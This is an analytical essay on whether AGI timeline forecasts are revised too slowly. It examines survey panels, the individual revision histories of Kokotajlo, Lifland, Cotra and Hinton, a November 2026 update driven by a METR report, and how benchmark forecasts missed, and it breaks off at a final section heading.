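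AI Impacts has tried to keep its surveys consistent, and says the questions have been almost identical in every round. Its invitations conceal the topic so that people with strong views about AGI are not more likely to reply, and it pays respondents and sends reminders. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates.

If respondents always differed from non-respondents in the same way, the bias would affect every date but not the changes between dates. Sarma and colleagues warn, for example, that optimists about AI may be over-represented. But the reply rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited responded and the analysts kept 1,580 of the responses. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies have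 been publishing less at the six venues. If those researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, as the heads of their companies do, then the survey has been losing the people with the earliest dates. Its medians would then have fallen more slowly than the field's opinion, even without any anchoring.

The answers behind the 2042 date were 21 months old at publication. Anyone who quotes it in late 2026 as the current view of AI researchers is relying on an outdated group forecast.

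### Asking the same people again

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first wave, in summer 2025, panellists estimated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, giving a probability for each level of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, a 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, an 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and a 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026.

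The panel included 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Of all the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% moved higher and 11% moved lower.

The 74% whose answers moved by a point or less were not necessarily anchored, because a point is a wide band on this scale, where the group averages all lie between 7 and just over 8. Someone who moved from 7.4 to 8.3, from a little above credit cards to a little above electricity, counts as unchanged. The other 26% moved up and down in almost equal numbers, although everyone had seen the same nine months of AI news. Some may have interpreted the news differently, and others may have forgotten their first answer and given a somewhat random one each time.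 Either would be the opposite of anchoring, and the average change of 0.20 hides both.

The most common answer changed more clearly. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade", with 38%, to "technology of the century", with 43%. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, so the two groups ended closer together, which would not have happened if the superforecasters had adjusted slowly.

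An impact rating can't be converted into years. A panellist could move AGI from 2050 to 2045 without changing the expected impact by 2040, or could raise the impact rating because of cheap AI products that have nothing to do with AGI. But the rating has one advantage over a median date for testing stickiness. It is an average over outcomes in a fixed year, so the martingale property applies to it directly, and an analyst could run Nordhaus's test on each panellist without first subtracting the drift that comes from time passing without news. The test compares one revision with the next, so it needs a third reading. Random variation in the answers would tend to make each revision reverse the last, making stickiness harder to detect.

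The panel first gave an AGI date in the same wave, so there is no revision to judge yet. The experts' median is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047, both on condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' other figures give a rough idea of how far their median should move by the next survey if little happens. They put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter between then and 2050, which leaves only a few per cent for the first couple of years. If about 1% falls in the first year, a year without AGI or news should move the median about three months later. If the experts answered 2050 again in spring 2027, that would then mean they had seen almost no net news. Given how much AI changed in the panel's first nine months, it might also mean that they were repeating their earlier answer.

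The panel date may also be sticky because panellists expect one another to be slow to recognise AGI. The milestone is the year in which more than half of them agree that AGI exists, so each panellist has to forecast the others' judgments. A panellist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2040, and that most colleagues will take five years to admit it, should answer 2045.

Asking the same people again may also create the effect that the panel is supposed to measure, because returning members have an earlier answer to adjust from. The institute could test for this by recruiting some new panellists from the same population before each repeat of the question. If returning members gave dates closer to the old median than the recruits did, the difference would be an estimate of how much their earlier answers had anchored them.

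## How individual forecasters have changed their dates

A list of a person's past forecasts can show how quickly they revise a date, which a survey can't. The best-documented lists are those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who compiled them in January 2026 from old posts, survey answers and Metaculus forecasts, and have extended them since. Each entry is a median date for TED-AI, or for whatever the forecaster was predicting at the time. Where a forecast gave only a year, they use the middle of that year, as do the "years away" figures below.

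### Kokotajlo's dates

| When stated | Median date | Years away | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | about 2070 | 52 | None in the record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 | None in the record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 9.6 | None in the record |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 7.9 | None in the record |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | None, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | Unchanged |
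| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.6 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | None, but the group had just published a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3.2 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons, and an impressive new model |

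The first two rows are the least reliable because they come from probabilities that Kokotajlo gave Metaculus for human-level machine intelligence by 2040, first 30% and later 40%. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the medians would be in the early 2060s and late 2040s, so his first revision may have been about fourteen years instead of twenty. The next drop, to 2030, came with a change of milestone.

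The record is firmer from November 2020. His date moved three years earlier over the next four years, then three and a half years later during 2025, in four steps of a year and a half or less. Because the date was so close, these small steps nearly doubled the distance to AGI in a year, from 2.5 years to 4.9. Assuming a constant hazard rate, his implied chance of AGI arriving in any given year fell from about 25% to 13%. By comparison, when Lifland moved his date from 2060 to 2050, the same yearly chance rose only from about 1.8% to 2.4%.

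Kokotajlo said he changed his date in February 2025 because he was convinced by Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He added that it probably convinced him because earlier events had already shaped his intuitions. One was the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. If he was right about himself, his 2027 date was already overdue for a change before the argument convinced him, so it had been sticky for a short time.

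In August, the day after discussing timelines with Greenblatt, he gave the end of 2029. He recommended Greenblatt's written view, probably the one in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, but it didn't. He now considered it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, and unlikely that full automation of AI research would follow quickly enough even if it did. He saw a reasonable case for raising the chance of full automation by 2033, but didn't think it outweighed the evidence against early dates.

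Greenblatt's reasoning also explains why a very near date can move later so quickly. A forecaster whose median is two and a half years away must put a lot of probability on fast progress starting almost immediately. If a year passes without it, much of that probability has to move to later dates.

### Lifland's dates

| When stated | Median date | Years away | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
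| 2021 | About 2060 | 39 | Rough agreement with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy |
| July 2022 | About 2050 | 28 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 14.5 | Forgotten, but probably GPT-4 and Ajeya Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 11 | Forgotten, but partly time with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 7.6 | Early versions of the group's first model, and high RE-Bench scores |
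| April 2025 | 2031 | 6.2 | The finished model's medians of 2027 and 2028 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 8.0 | Corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 9.6 | Early results from the group's second model |
| January 2026 | Start of 2035 | 9.0 | The finished second model, adjusted by judgment |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | 7.3 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |

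Lifland's 2021 figure is for transformative AI, and he says only that his view was roughly similar to Karnofsky's. The table leaves out the 2041 median he gave in 2020 because it was for Metaculus' weakly general AI.

His first five revisions all moved to earlier dates, by 10, 12, 3, 3 and 1 years. If each direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way one time in sixteen. The later revisions were also smaller, as they would be if he had been slowly catching up with an estimate he already had reason to hold.

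Whether his revisions shrank depends on the unit, however. Per year of elapsed time, his date moved about ten years at the start of the run and about three at the end. But the time he expected to remain until AGI fell by 28% in the first year and by the equivalent of 45% to 55% a year from 2024 onwards, so by that measure he was changing his mind faster. A forecaster whose old estimate was gradually losing its influence should have slowed down on both measures.

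A run of news pointing the same way explains Lifland's early steps at least as well as anchoring does. In July 2022, he wrote that he "and the crowd" had underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-4 followed, and then RE-Bench scores higher than he had guessed. The Metaculus date and the AI Impacts survey moved the same way in those years. But by the third surprise, he might have asked why he kept underestimating progress. One possible reason is that in 2021, by his own account, he discounted what people interested in AI safety said, on the rule of thumb that they are biased or selected towards early dates. If that discount was too large and he reduced it gradually, his date would have fallen in steps even if he had responded promptly to each piece of news.

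Colleagues also influenced Lifland's dates. He partly attributes his mid-2024 revision to the people he was spending time with, and he mentions Cotra's change of date as one probable reason for an earlier revision. In February 2025, Kokotajlo in turn moved his date later because of Lifland's argument. Their medians were 21 years apart in July 2022, 11 in January 2024 and 3 in April 2025. Two well-informed people who talk every week should converge, so this is no sign of a fault in either of them, but their two series of forecasts are not independent evidence.

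Since December 2024, Lifland has explained nearly every change to his date by the output of a model. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group wrote that its overall views were based partly on modelling and partly on intuition. Still, his dates followed the models in both directions. He moved from 2031 to 2033 when the team found errors in the first model, then to 2035 after early results from the second. If he had merely been lagging behind the evidence in April 2025, his next revision should have been earlier still. Instead it was later, which suggests that by April 2025 he had moved too far because of a faulty model.

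### The revision test applied to both

Time passing without news distorts Nordhaus's test of successive revisions. Measuring each revision as a proportional change in the predicted number of years until AGI removes most of the distortion, because a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate and hears no news always predicts the same number of years.

On that measure (using logarithms of the "years away" columns), regressing each revision on the one before it gives a slope of about 0.5 for Lifland and 0.3 for Kokotajlo. Both slopes are positive, as partial adjustment implies, but each is estimated from only eight or nine pairs of revisions and has a standard error of about 0.35, so neither is distinguishable from zero. In calendar years, the slopes are 0.6 for Lifland and 0.5 for Kokotajlo, but Lifland's slope falls to 0.3 without the first pair, his moves of 10 and 12 years.

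Kokotajlo's later record looks more like the opposite of stickiness. His date moved a total of four years between February 2025 and April 2026 and ended one year from where it started. He may have been updating sensibly in a confusing year, or overreacting slightly to each new piece of evidence. Augenblick and Rabin's movement test could help to tell which, if he had published a probability for the same year each time.

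### The jump of November 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its dates again between April and August. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder (AC) went from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. Both shifts were less than half the size of the April ones, and they may come partly from the new assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* the group's largest change since its founding, measured in proportion to the time left, where a sticky forecaster would have made a smaller change than the last one. They now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers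 without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the group's earliest dates, had put the median for SAR at the end of 2028, and Lifland had put it around 2030. The November update also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. At the top of that range, the median falls in 2027, the year Kokotajlo named in January 2025.

The main cause was a report that METR had published five days earlier, after four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even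 in Kokotajlo's version of their model. In August, the group had judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but it now put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of that scenario.

They kept the old model, with all its uncertain inputs, and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The median for SAR among the remaining futures was February 2027. This procedure leaves no room for partial adjustment, because nobody chooses how far to move the date. But it relies on the few runs in which the model happened to be fast enough, the part they had least reason to trust. They spent much of the update asking why the model had been wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and they settled on some time in 2027, later than the filtered model's date.

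The group responded within a week to METR's estimate, a result it had thought very unlikely. Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks many of these updates should have come months earlier. He asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling the public about their own pace. The August forecasts partly support his view, since Kokotajlo had then assumed slower growth than Anthropic's staff surveys implied, partly in deference to colleagues. Yet Mowshowitz also puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

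The economist Karthik Tadepalli, in contrast, came to think that people were updating too quickly. He first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed his mind and made the case against fast updating on 22 November in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He reasoned that companies whose researchers become more productive should also give them more computing power for experiments, so some of the acceleration credited to AI probably came from computing. His earlier piece had assumed that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster. He later worked out that on this assumption the company would rather fire 98% of them than lose its best AI models, which he doubted they would agree with. Answers from OpenAI's researchers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which in the same model would make overall progress only 1.1 times faster.

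Tadepalli's more basic objection is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with late AGI dates accept that AI may soon do AI research, but think the next stage will be slow because it needs data from other fields. The report should change their SAR dates a lot and their TED-AI dates only a little. So a sceptic who did not change an AGI date in November was not necessarily being stubborn.

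Outsiders can't determine how large a revision is warranted, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the company considered it proprietary and useful to competitors. If the true pace is at the bottom of METR's range, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.2 times instead of 1.7, and the pace would have been much less surprising under the August model.

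### Cotra and Hinton

Cotra's best-known revision, which moved her median from 2052 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022, had almost no news behind it. A commenter on an Astral Codex Ten essay about her report quoted her as attributing the change largely to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events. An outsider who compared her dates with the news might conclude that she had overreacted or was catching up on older developments.

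The commenter suspected that social pressure had shaped both figures. Cotra listed about five changes to her model, but none simply raised her estimate of algorithmic progress, which later proved to be the model's main error. The commenter took this to show that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start, and found it suspicious that her revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her. The person who replied, apparently Scott Alexander, disagreed. He said Cotra had little freedom to choose the number for algorithmic progress because she used the only study of its kind, and that looking more closely had made him believe the social explanation less. Her revision also came before the largest shift in opinion, which followed ChatGPT. The quoted sentence fits either account, since forecasters encounter both good arguments and social pressure by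 talking to people.

Cotra no longer gives a simple date. In April, *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) warned that when AI seems only a few years off, changing the definition can double or triple the median. She defines full automation of AI research as the point at which a leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace, a threshold she calls arbitrary. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) said that if the acceleration that METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the project or seen the unredacted report. Her extrapolation is conditional and isn't a median, so it can't be treated as a third revision of her 2040 date.

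Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, made the best-known change. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. A few days later he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. The middle of his range had dropped by more than two thirds. He said he changed his mind because chatbots had impressed him and because he had come to accept the argument that digital systems may learn better than brains, since many copies of one model can share what each has learned.

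In August 2025 he was still giving 5 to 20 years, which put both ends of the range two years later than in 2023. This is poor evidence that he was stuck, because a range that wide could still be reasonable after two years of news pointing to earlier or later arrival. It does show that one person can change a forecast sharply and then repeat the new one, all within a short time.

### Fifteen forecasters side by side

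The dates in FutureSearch's chart moved earlier, then later in 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Benjamin Todd was the only person to move earlier during 2025. These swings are hard to explain by anchoring, which should produce long runs in one direction. The post describes each period by the companies that seemed to be setting the pace, first OpenAI (ChatGPT), then xAI, Meta and Google (Gemini), then Anthropic.

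Besides its rounded dates and loose definition, the chart has only approximate confidence ranges, and its fifteen forecasters are not independent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027* together, and Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded a company together.

How people were selected for the chart matters more for judging stickiness. The chart includes only people who had published at least two precise forecasts with ranges. The post's author remarks that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and rarely update those they do make. The chart therefore probably leaves out the people most attached to their old dates.

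The author ends by noting that good reasoners shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update next, then admits to having a fair idea of their own next update. By the martingale rule, a forecaster who expects to update in a particular direction should do so at once, so the author is describing their own stickiness, and more directly than most forecasters do.

### Why some dates jump and others drift

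Much of the difference in how abruptly forecasters seem to change their dates comes from how often they publish. Lifland's largest proportional revision before November 2026, from 2050 to 2038, came after eighteen months without a statement. He then gave a new date every few months, and his revisions were smaller until the METR report. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, had published little in recent years before he gave three lectures arguing that much faster progress was likely within a year or two (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). With so few earlier statements, nobody can tell whether this apparently sudden change took a week or several years.

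Models and regular reviews split large changes into smaller ones. A team that keeps correcting its model will usually find a reason to shift its date by a year or two, as Lifland did three times between December 2024 and November 2025. The April and August 2026 updates came from planned reviews, whereas the group rushed out the November update because of the METR report. Planned reviews help catch slow trends that no single event would prompt anyone to write about, but they can't do much about a surprise.

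A change of employer has a less certain effect. Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 in 2022, the year he joined OpenAI, but his record contains two accounts of when he joined. In one, he arrived early in the year with a median of 2029 and worked there for months before his date moved. In the other, he arrived late in the year, when the median dropped. He broke with OpenAI in 2024, and his date stayed at 2027 until February 2025. Employers can also affect what forecasters publish without changing what they believe. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo was limited in what he could say in public while he worked at OpenAI, and Hinton said that he left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI.

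How far a forecaster's median moves also depends on the shape of their probability distribution. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo put 80% of his probability for AC between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's equivalent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Evidence that rules out slow progress therefore removes little probability from Kokotajlo's distribution and much more from Lifland's. Consistent with this, Lifland's median for SAR moved by about three years in November, and Kokotajlo's by between one and two. A forecaster with a long tail of late dates can change their date a lot while responding to the evidence in the same way as a colleague whose date hardly moves.

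A jump is easiest to judge when the forecaster has said beforehand what would cause one. In a comment under the April update, someone who appears to be an AI Futures Project author named evidence that would move the forecasts, including a METR trend that was clearly speeding up, a solid trend in how much AI helps programmers, and revenue from AI coding on course to pass the combined income of all software engineers. The group added the last two to its model in August. METR's November report was about how much AI was speeding up research at one company, which is close to the second kind of evidence. The comment did not say how many years each kind of evidence would move the forecasts. With those numbers, a reader could have checked in November whether the group had moved its dates as far as it said it would.

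## Whether missed short-term forecasts show that dates move too little

Nobody can score an AGI date until AGI arrives, but the people who give such dates also forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and jobs. Some of those forecasts have now come due, and many predicted slower change than occurred. One could argue from this that forecasters keep underestimating AI progress and fail to correct for it, so their AGI dates must also have moved too little. The evidence for each step of this argument is weaker than for the one before.

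### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results.

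| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these results had been independent, the superforecasters would have given about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts about 1 in 500. But the results all depended on how much language models would improve, so one mistaken view could have produced all four misses. The participants expected far more progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology.

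The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard math problems with answers that a computer can check. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the panel's experts had expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

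In late 2025, the panel predicted AI scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter under the post thought the jump was smaller than it looked. The test had 15 problems, and the previous top four models had each solved only one, but three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added two to the problems AI systems had already solved.

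In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was still below the forecast, but the best figure had risen by more than four fifths of the expected gain in less than three weeks.

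Scoring these forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates how one-sided the misses are. A record score can't fall, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by October, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year ends. The olympiad question had the same problem because it asked for the year of the first gold medal. If no AI had won one by 2025, nobody could yet have scored the forecasts of a win in 2040.

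### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

Another group of forecasters did much better over a full year. The research organization Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, had recruited most of the participants through X and its own newsletter. About half of the survey covered benchmarks related to AI research.

| Benchmark | Best score at first | Median forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
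| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly, and the SWE-bench forecast was too high. Epoch AI concluded that the median forecast was close to right except on Cybench. Respondents also gave 80% ranges, and between 70% and 87% of these contained the outcome on each of the five benchmarks, so most respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well.

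The FrontierMath result is less impressive than the table suggests, because the accurate overall figure came from mixing forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the median before o3 was about 30 points too low and the median after it about 10 points too high.

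Revenue was the group's worst miss. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI suggests that anchoring may have contributed, because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated number accounts for at most about 40% of the shortfall, and the rest came from expecting too little growth.

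Company leaders mostly missed in the other direction. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded seven months later that this wasn't true even at his own company. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged him more kindly, saying he had oversimplified. An anonymous tracker, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), counted one hit and four misses among five settled predictions by prominent people. It deliberately picks the loudest claims, so its count is weak evidence about company leaders in general.

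Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually happened within six to 18 months. Some promises therefore took up to three times as long as stated, which would matter a lot if the same ratio applied to forecasts several years out. One such forecast, which Anthropic gave the US government in March 2025, will soon come due. Anthropic expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* doubted.

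Forecasts about the wider economy were often right or too fast. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of business respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an AI tournament on Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, research output and, less strongly, economic measures.

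Older evidence also counts against a constant bias. About six years after AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's 32 milestones and judged that overall the researchers had got the pace of progress about right. The claim that forecasters keep missing in one direction therefore holds best for benchmark forecasts since 2022 by people outside the AI companies.

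### Halfway between two trends

Todd says that AI had progressed faster since 2024 than before, and that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether this would last. He says his own forecasts missed because he often placed them halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued.

This could be anchoring on the old trend, or it could be sensible hedging. Suppose a benchmark score stands at 5%, and would reach 10% in a year on the old trend and 20% on the new one. Someone who thinks the two trends equally likely could reasonably forecast 15%. If the new trend continues, that forecast will be too low, and so will the same person's forecasts for every other benchmark, because they all depend on which trend holds. Five low forecasts in one year would then be little more evidence of bias than one.

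How a forecaster's weights change over time helps distinguish hedging from anchoring. Suppose six months of fast progress is twice as likely if the new trend is lasting. A forecaster who gave the new trend 50% at the start of 2025 should then have given it 67% by the middle of the year, 80% by the end and 89% by mid-2026. An anchored forecaster would have stayed near 50%. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, which fits hedging followed by learning. However, he wrote this account after seeing the results.

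He also admits to a mistake unrelated to hedging. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 10% to 20% takes as long as one from 2% to 4%, but he had tended to expect a rise from 10% to only 12%. Someone who adds a fixed amount instead of multiplying will forecast too low each time, even if they revise their forecasts freely.

The panel's time-horizon forecast in spring 2026 is harder to excuse as hedging. It had the horizon rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Kokotajlo had assumed a doubling time of five and a half months until that April, which would have given 4.3 hours, and then switched to four months, which would have given 6.4 hours. Todd forecast six hours and thinks this is on track. The faster trend was about two years old by then, so the panel needed a reason to expect a slowdown to forecast a horizon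 below both of Kokotajlo's.

The experts apparently did expect a slowdown. They gave a 50% chance that an AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. Combined with their forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, this implies only one doubling about every three years after 2026. The superforecasters expected eight hours sooner, by 2028. The two expert medians may come from different people, but they still suggest that the experts trusted the trend for a few months and largely doubted it after that.

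### Whether forecasters failed to correct themselves

A missed forecast was wrong when it was made, but it is evidence of stickiness only if the same forecaster later had the chance to revise it and moved too little. The 2022 tournament can't show this, because participants stopped updating on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters who gave the olympiad gold a 2.3% chance may have changed their minds completely by the following spring.

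The panel is better evidence, because the institute published a paper on the tournament's misses in September 2025, two months before the panel gave its low forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro. But the panellists may not have read it, and not all of them had taken part in the tournament.

The panel's error can't be blamed entirely on news that nobody could have expected, because the AI Digest's respondents had already made better forecasts. Around the start of 2025, their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%. In August, after eight more months of progress, the typical panellist forecast less than 32% for the end of 2026. But the AI Digest's respondents were unusual, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and an enthusiastic group will look well informed in a year when progress is fast.

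Some forecasters overcorrected. Epoch AI's reviewer expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, and later said he had read too much into o3's sudden jump. The respondents who answered after o3 made the same mistake on a smaller scale. This is consistent with the card experiments, in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, but one benchmark can't establish that the same pattern holds here.

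### From benchmarks to an AGI date

A forecaster who made wrong benchmark predictions and was slow to correct them may still have a reasonable AGI date. How far a benchmark surprise should move that date depends on how closely the forecaster thinks benchmark progress is connected to the arrival of AGI.

Suppose someone in 2022 put the chance of AGI arriving by 2050 at 20% and the chance of an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%, roughly as the tournament's superforecasters did. Two different sets of beliefs would produce both forecasts.

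| | Close connection | Loose connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of gold by 2025 if AGI arrives by 2050 | 5% | 3% |
| Chance of gold by 2025 if it doesn't | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Overall chance of gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Chance of AGI by 2050 after the gold | 44% | 26% |

Both forecasters are equally surprised, but one should more than double their probability of AGI by 2050, while the other should raise theirs by about six percentage points. Someone who knows only that the forecast missed can't tell which revision was warranted.

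Accurate benchmark forecasts don't seem to be linked to any particular AGI date either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but scored no better. Their average score on the research benchmarks was −0.014, against +0.059 for people with later dates (higher is better), a difference that could easily be chance. A person can expect rapid benchmark progress and a late AGI, as Ege Erdil does, if they think benchmarks measure only a small part of what AGI requires. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise treats it as naive to draw a conclusion about the group's HLMI date, which was 2030, directly from its accurate benchmark forecasts.

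FrontierMath covers very little of the professional work that an AI must master to meet the panel's definition of AGI. Even RE-Bench, which METR designed to track AI research, consists of well-defined tasks with quick feedback, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs in progress at once. Epoch AI's reviewer quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful as fast as people with long timelines predict.

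Revenue is the main evidence against that remark, since customers pay for usefulness. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and according to Todd it had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which assumed very fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP, so revenue can beat every forecast while GDP and employment hardly change. A forecaster whose AGI date depends on machines replacing most office work would still lack the most important evidence.

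Mathematics gives the clearest example of a large forecasting error that can't be used to adjust AGI dates. Todd notes that AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to validate the proof. If the proof holds, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late. Yet the same survey put HLMI, which covers every task, in 2042, twelve years earlier than the maths problem. The respondents may have thought such problems were beyond human workers too, or may not have compared their answers. In either case, subtracting 28 years from the HLMI date would be absurd, since it would give 2014.

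### Forecasters who saw their misses

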